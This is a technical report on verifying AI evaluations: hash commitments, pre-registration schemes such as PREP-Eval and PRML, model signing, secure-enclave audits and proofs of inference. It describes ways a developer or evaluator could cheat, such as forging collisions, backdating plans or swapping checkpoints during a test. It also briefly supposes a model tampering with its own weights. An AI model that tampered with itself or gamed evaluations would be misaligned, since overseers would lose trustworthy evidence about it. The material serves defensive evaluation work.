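The simplest defence is to use a stronger hash function, either SHA-256 or SHA-3. This protects against all four possible cheats, since there is no known collision attack on the full version of either function. For a new commitment, it takes almost no extra work.

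A registry should also refuse SHA-1, not just recommend a better function. Leurent and Peyrin warn that SHA-1 can endanger an internet connection even if the two computers would normally choose another function, because an attacker between them can force them to use it. If a registry accepts SHA-1, a dishonest developer can choose it without having to force anyone.

Stevens advises making a few trivial, unpredictable changes to a document someone else prepared before signing it. Certificate authorities do this with serial numbers. Germany's 2008 rules for legally binding signatures allowed SHA-1 in certain certificates until 2010 if the serial number had at least 20 random bits. With 20 random bits, an attacker would have to prepare about a million collisions to cover every possible number, as Sullivan explains in *Why it's harder to forge a SHA-1 certificate*.

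From September 2016, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 164* (2016) raised the required randomness in website certificates' serial numbers to 64 bits. According to the ballot, an attacker would then need a "much harder preimage attack". This slightly overstates the protection, because an attacker could still prepare a collision for one serial number and hope to receive it. But each attempt would cost US$45,000 and have a one in 18 billion billion chance of success.

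In an AI test, the evaluator and the developer can each send the other a random string to put at the start of the data they hash. The deadline for publishing the digest should be short, because the recipient can start looking for a collision once the string arrives. To finish Leurent and Peyrin's attack within an hour, a cheat would need more than 900,000 graphics cards of the type they used, even if the work could be divided perfectly. Newer cards are faster, so fewer would be needed. An hour is enough for an honest developer, because hashing even a large checkpoint takes only minutes.

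This defence is harder for the public to check than for the two parties. Stevens notes that people who rely on a certificate cannot verify that its serial number was random. Böck (2019), in *Trouble with a missing random bit in serial numbers*, reports that many certificate authorities had mistakenly used 63 random bits where the rules required 64. The missing bit hardly matters for security, since it only doubles the chance of a lucky guess. Collusion would be far more serious, because an evaluator who wants to help a developer could share the string months in advance. The parties could avoid this by using a number that neither controls, such as the result of a public lottery draw on an agreed date.

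If the committing party publishes the whole file when it opens the commitment, anyone can look for data that has no apparent purpose. This works well for short text files but less well for complex formats such as PDF. Stevens and colleagues say that nobody could tell from one of their election PDFs, even by examining every bit, that eleven other files had the same hash. The PDFs did contain a hidden image full of random bits, which a suspicious reader could have questioned, but few people examine a PDF that closely.

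Nobody can read through billions of weights, so finding collision data in a checkpoint requires software such as the detector that Git uses. Deng and colleagues tried a more general method, training a small neural network to recognise collision data from its irregular appearance. After training on one model file, the network recognised such data in another almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images was 57%, little better than guessing. If a detector like this finds nothing in a type of file it was not trained on, that is weak evidence that the file contains no collision data.

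Inspection also conflicts with secrecy. If a test is too hazardous to publish, only an agreed inspector can examine it, and the public has to trust that inspector. Opening a few items from a hash tree does not solve this, because the rest remain uninspected.

Older versions of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, combined MD5 and SHA-1, but Leurent and Peyrin estimate that a collision in both at once would cost only US$720,000.

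The cost of finding two files that match in both SHA-1 and MD5 is so low because an attacker can combine collisions. If a file contains 64 successive SHA-1 collisions, the attacker can choose between two alternatives at each one, which gives 2^64 different files with the same SHA-1 digest. An MD5 digest has 128 bits, so by the birthday effect, two of these files are likely to match in MD5 as well. The 64 collisions, at about US$11,000 each, account for nearly all of the cost.

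The same argument applies to other functions that process a file block by block. Attacking two of them together is roughly as hard as attacking the stronger one, so publishing a SHA-1 digest next to a SHA-256 digest adds almost no security. Publishing digests from two strong functions protects against a break in one of them only if whoever checks the opening requires both digests to match. If either match is enough, a cheat can choose which function to attack.

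## How AI tests are pre-registered today

Few AI evaluators make hash commitments, although anyone can make one with SHA-256 in minutes and no published attack breaks SHA-256. Those who pre-register a test mostly do so to plan and document their work, which does not require a hash. Without one, outsiders have to trust whoever keeps the plan. A small tool called PRML adds a hash and an independent date.

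### PREP-Eval

Carro and colleagues give the most detailed instructions so far. Their protocol, PREP-Eval, divides a test into six phases:

1. Goals and objectives: the evaluators explain why they are testing, what they want to measure and what would count as success.
2. Evaluation design: they choose their methods, justify the choice and specify the analysis.
3. Project plan: they set out the timetable, resources and expected outputs.
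4. Data collection: they carry out pilot runs and then the full test.
5. Data analysis: they do the planned analysis and look into unexpected patterns.
6. Conclusions and review: they draw conclusions, note what went wrong and write the final report.

The evaluators register the plan at step 3.2, the end of the third phase, by uploading it to a repository that records the date. They can publish the plan, or keep it private and show it to a review board or another trusted third party. In the last step, 6.4, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

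After registration, pilot runs may lead evaluators to change the procedure, and a first look at the data may lead them to change the analysis. Carro and colleagues accept such changes if the evaluators can explain them clearly, so it is important that nobody can alter the original plan.

PREP-Eval describes how scientists use the Open Science Framework, a repository where a dated plan can stay hidden until the researchers release it. Its main text does not mention hashes. Storing a hidden plan this way works much like a hash commitment, except that readers trust the repository's operator instead of a hash function. The evaluator also has to give the operator a copy of the plan, which is a drawback if the plan describes a hazardous test.

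Carro and colleagues suggest that teams working in short cycles keep successive versions of the plan in a system such as GitHub. This gives a detailed history, but most Git projects still identify versions by SHA-1, and the dates come from the author's computer. Evaluators who rely on GitHub can address both problems by adding a SHA-256 digest with an independent date.

Carro and colleagues also consider evaluators who run a test first and then register it as if it were new. They argue that public registration discourages this because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, which are hard to make once the test is finished. The argument comes from science, where repeating an experiment can take months. Evaluators can often rerun an AI test in hours, so the possibility of being asked for small changes deters them much less.

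Five of the six examples in PREP-Eval apply the protocol to existing studies, including one that searched for prompts that make the language model GPT-3 state falsehoods. The sixth is a hypothetical choice between two face recognition systems, so none of the six is a test that somebody registered in advance. Three examples stop at registration. In the other three, Carro and colleagues go through all six phases and act as auditors, pointing out what the original papers left out. The examples show that the template fits very different tests, but they cannot show whether registration would have changed what the evaluators did or reported, because the results of the existing studies were already known.

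Carro and colleagues advise against using PREP-Eval for tests with very short timelines, purely exploratory work, and routine tests with settled methods. They consider it most valuable when the results will serve as evidence, for example in an audit. A dangerous-capability test run shortly before a model's release is meant as evidence but often has a very short timeline.

### What government testers fix in advance

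The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, deals with the time pressure by registering its tests before it has access to the model. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024, its staff write, review and approve the experiments in advance, along with a draft of the report. The registration covers the tasks, scoring and analysis, the humans or other models used for comparison, and the kind of headline claims the team expects to make.

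UK AISI pre-registers its tests internally so that the team can agree on what the report will look like, leave little work for the testing period, and give research directors and outside advisers time to comment. An internal registration does not let an outsider check that the plan was written before the tests were run.

The registration leaves out the final prompts, the final setup and the sampling settings. Evaluators find these through *elicitation*, in which they try prompts and tools to get the best performance from a model. Elicitation requires access to the model, so UK AISI registers guidelines for it instead. UK AISI also uses separate tasks for elicitation and for the scored test, since a prompt tuned on the scored tasks would make the model look more capable than it is.

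To make this procedure checkable, an evaluator could publish two hash commitments. The first, published before the developer grants access, would cover the tasks, scoring code, threshold and search guidelines. The second, published after the search but before the scored run, would cover the final prompts and settings. Without the second commitment, the evaluator could run the scored tasks with several prompts and report whichever result it preferred.

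In 2024, UK AISI had not yet set a threshold for every worrying capability. It said it aimed to eventually link each one to a set of tests and define in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold.

In the United States, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models and AI agents, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three groups of practices: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to PRML's author, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to pre-registration in science. The practices are voluntary, and NIST asked readers which were already established and which were still emerging.

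Nine countries and the European Union built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Under this guide, evaluators should specify what they are testing for before they develop or run a test. If they adjust prompts or scoring rules between runs, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guide does not cover adversarial testing of a model's safeguards or tests of how a model tends to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for some problems in testing AI agents.

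A log of changes helps readers who trust the evaluator, but it gives a sceptic little assurance, because the evaluator can write the whole log on the last day. A threshold printed next to the score has the same weakness.

### PRML, from plan to receipt

PRML, short for Pre-Registered ML Manifest, is an open file format for a single claim about a test, such as an accuracy of at least 85% on a certain dataset. One developer created it in 2026 and sells related services through an Estonian company, Falsify OÜ. A PRML file, or *manifest*, has nine required fields:

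| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Format version | prml/0.1 |
| Identifier of the claim | A long, partly random number |
| Time of creation | 1 May 2026, 12:00 |
| Metric | Accuracy |
| Comparator | At least |
| Threshold | 0.85 |
| Dataset | Its name and SHA-256 digest |
| Random seed | 42 |
| Producer | The organisation making the claim |

Falsify, the project's software, takes the evaluator through these steps:

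1. Write: the evaluator fills in the fields. Only the dataset's name and digest go into the manifest, so the test items can stay secret.
2. Lock: the program rewrites the manifest in a fixed form and computes its SHA-256 digest. In one published example, the manifest is 316 bytes long and the digest begins 9cb2a71b.
3. Timestamp: the evaluator sends the manifest to a public registry, which can obtain a trusted timestamp for the digest.
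4. Log: the registry can also enter the record in a transparency log. This step is optional.
5. Test: the evaluator runs the test and enters the score. The program recomputes the digest and reports a pass, a fail or tampering.
6. Check: anyone with the manifest and the receipt can verify the timestamp and the log entry on their own computer, offline and without trusting the registry.

In the published example, the model scores 0.934 and passes. If somebody then lowers the threshold in the manifest from 0.85 to 0.80, the digest changes to one that begins 77559d46. The program reports tampering, even though the model would have passed with either threshold, because the manifest is no longer the one the evaluator locked.

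PRML uses an internet standard, RFC 3161, for its trusted timestamps. The timestamp service receives a digest of the manifest, adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. It does not need to see the manifest itself, so an evaluator can date a plan without showing it to anyone.

A transparency log is a public record in which outsiders can detect if somebody later removes or changes an entry. PRML uses Rekor, a log run by the open-source project Sigstore. Rekor arranges its entries in a hash tree, as an evaluator can do with test items, and Sigstore signs the root. If Sigstore later removed an entry, the new root would be inconsistent with the signed roots that other people had saved. Falsify's sample receipt is for entry number 76,716,892. A tree of about that size has fewer than 2^27 entries, so a proof that the entry is in the tree takes at most 27 digests, or 864 bytes.

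The log therefore makes the record harder to hide or rewrite, but the date in the sample receipt comes from the timestamp. Sigstore runs both the log and the timestamp service for that receipt, so having two services gives less assurance to a reader who distrusts Sigstore. A cautious evaluator could get another timestamp from an unrelated service. The receipt also depends on signatures that may not stay secure, and PRML's author has sought funding for work to keep receipts from 2026 verifiable in 2036.

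The manifest becomes public by default. In a sealed mode, the registry publishes only the hash and the timestamps, which is closer to a commitment. Most fields in a manifest would be easy to guess, but Falsify generates an identifier with up to 74 random bits. If the identifier stays secret, a computer that tests a hundred million candidates per second would need about six million years to try them all. The secret identifier works as a salt against ordinary attackers, although a separate 256-bit salt would be much stronger.

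### Why every byte has to be fixed

Changing how a plan is written changes its digest, even if the meaning stays the same. A threshold can be written as 0.85 or 0.850, the fields can appear in a different order, and Windows programs often end a line with two bytes where Linux programs use one. An honest evaluator who opens a manifest in another text editor and saves it again could therefore appear to have tampered with it.

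PRML avoids this by converting each manifest to a standard form before hashing it. According to Falsify, this form uses one character encoding (UTF-8) and one kind of line ending, sorts the fields and finishes with exactly one line break. If C is the conversion and m is the manifest, the commitment is

com = SHA-256(C(m))

The conversion must always turn the same plan into the same bytes, or honest evaluators will fail the check. It must also prevent the same bytes from being read as two different plans, or a dishonest evaluator could open one commitment in two ways without finding a collision. For example, if a manifest listed the threshold twice, first as 0.80 and then as 0.85, a program that reads the first value and one that reads the last would compute the same digest but use different thresholds to decide which models passed. To prevent such ambiguities, a program must reject any file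 that does not follow the rules exactly.

Writing such rules was harder than PRML's author expected. According to *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, the first version, in Python, took a weekend, but later versions in JavaScript, Go and Rust each revealed a different bug in the specification itself.

The four programs now agree on 21 reference manifests, and the project also has 60 faulty files that programs should reject. The agreement is good evidence that the rules can be followed in different programming languages, but weaker evidence that the rules are sound, because the same person wrote all four programs and could have made the same mistake in each. Falsify calls the four programs independent in one place but acknowledges in another that no independent implementation exists yet.

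*Independent cryptographic review of PRML* is the developer's request for US$6,000 to fund an outside review. The reviewers would check whether two programs can produce different bytes for the same criteria, and whether one sealed commitment can be opened as different criteria. The second check concerns binding, the property that everything else depends on. SHA-256 has had more than twenty years of public scrutiny, so for now a mistake in the rules for converting criteria to bytes is a more likely weakness than a collision.

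### What a receipt does not prove

Falsify acknowledges that a receipt proves only that the manifest existed no later than the date on the timestamp. The receipt does not prove that the test took place after that date, that the reported score is true or that the threshold was sensible.

An evaluator who already knows the score could still lock a manifest with a threshold chosen to suit it, and the receipt would look normal. Locking the manifest before the developer grants access to the model prevents this.

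The nine fields also include no separate field for the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts or the model, all of which can affect a score. In the earlier example, allowing three attempts instead of one turned a pass into a fail. An evaluator could make that switch without changing the manifest, unless the metric's name specifies the number of attempts. One remedy is to put the prompts, settings and scoring code in the same archive as the test items, so the dataset digest covers them too.

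Evaluators can also lock several manifests with different thresholds and later show the one that suits them. The registry does not require an account, so people can type any name in the producer field. With public manifests, a reader can at least search for others on the same test. In sealed mode, two manifests with thresholds of 80% and 85% look like unrelated strings.

A registration can be persuasive even if its timestamp does not prove that the run came later. PRML's author used it in a test of SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark for AI-written text, and fixed and timestamped six pass marks on 11 October 2026, before the main run. The watermark missed the pass mark in 4 of 12 outcomes. Somebody who chose the pass marks afterwards to make the watermark look good would probably have chosen easier ones. The author also published every output, so others can recompute the scores.

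### How people identify model files

A registered test also needs a fixed model, but evaluators often identify the model only by name. Falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, an add-on for UK AISI's testing software Inspect, has an example that labels the model "claude-3.5-sonnet@2025-10-01". Such a label refers to whatever the developer provides under that name. Outside testers who use a model through the developer's service cannot do much better on their own, because they need the checkpoint to compute its digest.

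When a model's files are available, a developer can use *model signing* to commit to all of them at once. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool that hashes every file in the model's folder, using SHA-256 by default, and lists the names and digests in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest, either with its own key or through Sigstore, which links the signature to an identity such as an email address and records it in a public log. A user then recomputes the digests and checks the signature. The check fails if any file has changed.

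Signing mainly protects users from outsiders, but a signed SHA-256 manifest can also serve as a commitment. The developer only has to publish the manifest, or a salted digest of it, before the test, with an independent date.

Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, uses both SHA-1 and SHA-256. Each model there is a Git project, and Git identifies each version by a 160-bit SHA-1 digest, written as 40 hexadecimal characters. Weight files are too large for Git, so the project holds a short text file, called a *pointer*, in place of each one. The pointer contains the size and SHA-256 digest of the weight file, which Hugging Face stores separately.

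| Identifier | What it covers | Hash function | Binding against the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name or version label | Whatever the developer provides under it | None | No |
| Hugging Face version identifier | All files in one version | SHA-1 | No |
| Git identifier of a small file | One settings file, for example | SHA-1 | No |
| Digest in a pointer | One large file, usually weights | SHA-256 | Yes |
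| OpenSSF signed manifest | Every file it lists | SHA-256 by default | Yes |

A researcher who records the 40-character identifier can be confident that no outsider has changed the files since, because that would take a second preimage. But the identifier is a poor commitment by the developer, because it covers the weights only through the pointers, which are linked to it by SHA-1. Publishing the SHA-256 digest of each weight file solves this for the weights but not for the small files that accompany them, such as the settings and the template that formats each conversation, which can also affect a score. A developer who wants to commit to a model on Hugging Face should list SHA-256 digests for all the files, as the OpenSSF tool does.

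With an optional PRML command, the evaluator can attach the model's SHA-256 digest to the test result and the locked manifest. The person who ran the test supplies this digest, so the record does not prove that this checkpoint produced the score.

### Uptake

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of pre-registration in about 102,000 published test results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests). It measured how much of the information a reader needs was available for each benchmark. The median was 10.7%, or three out of 28 fields. The field for a link to a pre-registration was filled in for 0.0% of benchmarks, which must mean none, because one in 635 would have rounded to 0.2%.

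The 0.0% figure for pre-registration is better evidence that readers cannot find registrations in the usual places than that none exist. Reuel and colleagues filled in most fields automatically from existing collections of benchmark descriptions and test results, and the formats they list for these collections have no field for pre-registration. They could easily have missed a registration mentioned in a research paper. The only other field at 0.0%, which records whether a benchmark is still maintained, depends on voluntary entries.

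Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on AI testing and used them to develop a framework, in which they recommend that evaluators publicly register or commit to a protocol before a run. They also mention "hashes of non-public preregistration" as one way to be transparent when a plan must stay secret. But their public platform mostly covers information that evaluators already publish, because forms that require more have rarely caught on. They leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems.

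Reuel and colleagues found that published results omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test in 96.5% of the cases they examined. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9%, and the limit on answer length from 95.6%. In 180 cases, a developer and an outside party had both reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outside parties gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

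These gaps matter for commitments because a reader who receives a committed settings file needs to compare it with the settings of the actual run. The gaps may also help explain why results disagree. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold.

The survey's data format has a field for a digest of the detailed results file, and contributors can choose between SHA-256 and MD5. Either can detect a damaged download. MD5 does not protect against a contributor who prepares two versions of a file with the same digest, so there is little reason to keep it as an option.

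Uptake of PRML itself has been very low. In May 2026 its author publicly predicted that at least three outside contributors would join within 14 days, and none did. The format appears in several public lists, including UK AISI's page of extensions for Inspect and an OECD catalogue of AI tools, but Falsify says a listing is not adoption or an endorsement. By late August no paying customer had completed a pilot.

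The author will stop developing PRML and only maintain it if, by 1 February 2027, nobody requires a PRML receipt before accepting a test, no testing framework has built the format in as an option, and no paid project has closed. An earlier version of this rule had a deadline of 1 December 2026 and counted only adoption by a testing framework. The author published a correction explaining the change, as evaluators would do under PREP-Eval when they depart from a plan.

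### The Singapore count

The author's main evidence that PRML is needed comes from 29 case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The author could work out the rule for passing in only three of them, and just one included an explicit number. The author has a financial interest in this finding, both in raising money for the tool and in running the company that sells services around it.

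In the sandbox's official template, the AI Verify Foundation, which helps run the programme, asks participants to describe "interpretation/thresholds", meaning the standard they used to tell good results from bad. According to the template, participants have to publish only limited details, not the test results. Some of the other 26 may therefore have fixed a clear threshold before testing and kept it confidential, so the count is weak evidence of how carefully the companies planned their tests.

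The sandbox also offers little evidence about dangerous-capability tests. According to the OECD, it covers applications built on language models, not the underlying models, and looks at risks such as invented answers and leaks of personal data. It does not grant regulatory approval, so a company has less reason to prove its threshold to a sceptic than a developer would if a release depended on the result.

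### Contracts and managed test plans

An assurance firm that tests AI systems for paying clients told PRML's author that the firm's test plans already fix the criteria before testing starts. The author calls this the strongest objection so far and accepts that the need for a separate tool may be narrower than it seemed.

The firm is probably right about its own clients. When a client and a tester sign a plan, each keeps a copy, and neither can change the threshold without the other noticing. A court can compare the copies if there is a dispute, so a hash would add little. Carro and colleagues also suggest that PREP-Eval could supply the requirements for such a contract, which would give small companies a ready-made list of things to agree on.

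A contract may also be enough for a regulator that can demand to see it and has no reason to suspect both parties. Within a single company, an approved plan in a records system that the testing team cannot edit serves the same purpose.

A contract is not enough for people who cannot see it, such as the company's customers, outside researchers and the public. They learn only that a plan existed, and they hear it from parties who benefit from being believed. A contract also gives weak protection when both signatories want the same result. A developer who pays for a test wants its model to pass, and the tester may want to be hired again. If the score is disappointing, they can sign a new plan with an easier threshold, backdate it and destroy the original.

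Publishing a salted SHA-256 digest of the signed plan, with an independent timestamp, would make it much harder for the two parties to replace the plan later. They could sign a second plan, but it would not match the published digest. To get around this, they would have to commit to both versions in advance, and a registry that checks identities and lists every test would expose that. Falsify sells a version of this combination, in which both sides sign the plan before testing and receive a record that others can verify. An assurance firm could do the same without PRML by hashing the signed document with a salt and publishing the digest on the day of signing. The contract could stay confidential, and the firm could still show it to a regulator later.

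## Whether the committed checkpoint is the model that was tested

A checkpoint's digest identifies a specific file, but most outside evaluators never receive that file. They send their questions to the developer's online service, and the answers do not show which checkpoint produced them. A PRML receipt does not rule out two kinds of substitution. The developer could commit to one checkpoint, answer the evaluator's questions with a more cautious one, and later open the commitment without any mismatch. It could also test the committed checkpoint and then offer its customers a different one.

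*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that developers have a motive for such swaps, because the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an audit. The paper compares the risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some of the company's cars used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and other readings to recognise an official test, and let their emission controls underperform at all other times. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

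### Comparing a service's answers with a known model

An evaluator with a genuine copy of the model can compare its answers with those of the service. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that told different models' writing apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of one family about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues used the same approach to try to tell four models from their compressed versions, which store each weight in fewer bits. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. When asked directly, the models correctly reported their size or compression less than 5% of the time.

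A provider can also hide a substitute by using it for only some of the questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of questions an auditor then needs:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of questions that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of its answers reveals the swap, and δ is the auditor's accepted chance of missing the swap. If a tenth of the questions go to the substitute and a fifth of its answers reveal the swap, 150 questions reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. For compressed models, q depends heavily on the model and the questions. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider that recognises the questions of a well-known test can send all of them to the genuine model.

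These methods are useful for models that anyone can download. For a proprietary model, usually only the developer has a genuine copy, so an outsider has nothing to compare the answers with.

### How protected hardware attests to what it runs

A *secure enclave* is a protected environment inside a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the owner of the computer cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. *Double Blind Evals* describes how an outsider can use that key to find out what an enclave is running:

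1. Measure: as the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application.
2. Sign: the chip signs a report with these digests, a fresh public key for the enclave, and a random number that the outsider has just sent.
3. Check: the outsider verifies the manufacturer's certificate, makes sure that the random number is the right one, and compares the digests with those of the software it expects.
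4. Send: if everything matches, the outsider sends its secret files over a connection that only this enclave can decrypt.

The signed report is called an *attestation*. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. The digests are informative only if the outsider knows which software they were computed from, so ideally anyone can rebuild that software from public source code and get the same bytes.

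An evaluator and a developer can both check an enclave's signed attestation report before the evaluator sends the enclave the test and the developer sends it the weights. Because the chip signs this report before the weights arrive, attestation covers them only if the enclave's software also hashes them and includes the digest in a later signed report.

### The rehearsal of 2024 and the pilot of 2026

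In 2024, UK AISI and Anthropic rehearsed such a test with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, a program for running jointly approved code on private data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, a small and old language model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's test. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with built-in support for enclaves.

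The process took 28 minutes, but moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation on a joint call. The researchers could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

A test with real secrets followed two years later. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an enclave. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed, covering hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own unreleased prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to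 OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

The pilot kept the test and the weights secret, but it did not establish which weights the evaluators had tested. According to the technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, the attested digests cover the software, and Google streamed the weights into the enclave as it started up. The report mentions no digest of the weights, so AVERI had to take Google's word that the file was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and that Google's customers use the same file. Isaac and colleagues do not claim otherwise, since their announcement is about confidentiality.

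*Double Blind Evals* suggests a future use in which an advanced model that tampered with its own weights would cause a mismatch and stop the enclave. This would work only if the enclave measured the weights, and it could do the same in an ordinary test. Its software would hash the weights as they arrive, together with the developer's salt, and include the hash in a signed report. The evaluator could then compare the hash with the commitment the developer published before the test.

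### What the evaluators still had to trust

Every attestation depends on the hardware makers, which in the pilot were Intel for the main processor and NVIDIA for the GPU. If a chip's secret keys leak, or the manufacturer certifies a false key, somebody can sign a report for software that never ran. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by measuring how long operations take.

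An enclave is meant to remove the need to trust the cloud operator, unless that operator colludes with the hardware maker. In the pilot, however, Google developed the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that relying on Google's attestation service increases the trust placed in Google. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to convince a sceptic, because the evidence about Google's model came partly from Google. An independent verifier and another company's cloud would make the result more persuasive.

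The third thing to trust is the code. A developer may want to hide parts of the program that runs its model, and an evaluator parts of its scoring program. PySyft lets each side black out code that calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's code did not fit this scheme, because replacing all its proprietary components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but independent parties cannot reproduce the exact builds because they depend on Google's private signing keys.

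Even if the enclave hashed the weights, code that the evaluator cannot inspect could hash the committed checkpoint and then generate answers from another file. To prevent this, code that the evaluator can inspect has to hash every file the developer loads and pass only those files to the model program.

### A prototype that attests to the weights

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built at the University of Cambridge, that closes most of this gap. An enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the test data, runs the test, and signs a statement that links all three digests to the score. The statement goes into a transparency log. When the developer later offers the model to users, a second enclave hashes the weights it receives and does not start if the digest differs from the one in the log. Each answer then comes with a signed record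 of the model's digest, the user's prompt and the test result. A user could check from this record that the answer came from the model that was tested.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in an Amazon enclave that could not use a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost US$5.80, compared with US$2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave and US$0.12 on a GPU. Running without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with suitable GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

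Memory limits also forced them to compress the model, which then answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Their protocol lets a developer test the compressed version and offer the full one, with an attestation that the first came from the second. The attestation does not prove that the two models are equally capable. In a dangerous-capability test, a gap of 7.5 percentage points could turn a fail into a pass. The developer should commit to the exact version it will release, and the evaluator should test that one.

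Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit in hardware enclaves from several manufacturers. Someone would then have to break every enclave to fake a matching result on all of them. But using more enclaves also raises the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one could expose the weights or the test.

Enclaves now run large models with much less overhead than the prototype suggests. The GPU in the Gemini pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 140-gigabyte checkpoint, and *Double Blind Evals* describes clusters of enclaves for frontier models as a next step. McCann-Sayles and Verma report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026) that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain has run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in enclaves on eight GPUs. They report that encryption added 6.7% to the running time in normal use and 33.4% when a tool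 recorded the model's internal activity. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform, so they have an interest in low figures.

The difference arises because encryption slows traffic between the main processor and the GPU. Normally, the GPU replays a stored sequence of operations for each token after a single instruction. With the recording tool, the processor must issue hundreds of instructions one by one, and each has to cross the encrypted link. Running another model in this slower mode without the tool produced a similar overhead (33.1%, against 38.3% with the tool). Evaluators who need only the model's answers can avoid most of this overhead.

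Some cloud services already offer attestation to ordinary users. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes, in a form outsiders can verify, which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved. A developer could use the same method to show customers the digest it committed to before the test.

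### Proofs that a committed model gave an answer

Cryptography can also, without special hardware, link an answer to a model. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, then sends a *proof of inference* with each answer. This is a file showing that the committed weights produce that answer to the evaluator's question. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the evaluator learns nothing else about the weights. Balan and colleagues point out that such a proof works even if the evaluator can reach the model only through an online service.

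The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. The usual methods add cryptographic work to every elementary step of the computation, which typically makes it at least a thousand times slower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM, one of the best such systems, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. With one proof for each answer, a test of 500 items would take 54 hours, and longer for frontier models, which are far larger.

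Anchuri and colleagues save time by checking a small random part of the computation. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function φ:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

Here a_j is the value of neuron j, and w_ij is the weight on the connection from neuron i. The check then works as follows:

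1. Before the test, the developer commits to all the weights in a hash tree, since nobody could check single weights against a plain digest of the checkpoint.
2. It runs the model on the evaluator's question, sends the answer, and commits to the value of every neuron in a second hash tree.
3. The evaluator sends a random number, which selects a path from an output neuron back to the input, with one neuron in each layer.
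4. The developer opens the weights and values needed to recalculate each neuron on the path.
5. The evaluator checks these against both hash trees and repeats the calculations.

The order prevents the developer from adjusting the values to suit the path. Checking isolated neurons would be less effective, because the differences between two models appear mostly in the later layers. A path also ends at the evaluator's own question, which the developer cannot change.

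| Llama-2-7B | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's time for the proof | 388 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds |
| Evaluator's time to check it | 2.4 seconds | 12 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kilobytes | 3.4 megabytes |
| What it checks | Every step | One path per random number |

The method is about 67,000 times faster for the developer. In experiments, Anchuri and colleagues distinguished Llama-2-7B from the version its developer had trained further for conversation. This is encouraging for safety tests, because a cautious checkpoint and a less cautious one may also differ by further training. They also tried to forge the neurons' values, but no forgery came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks.

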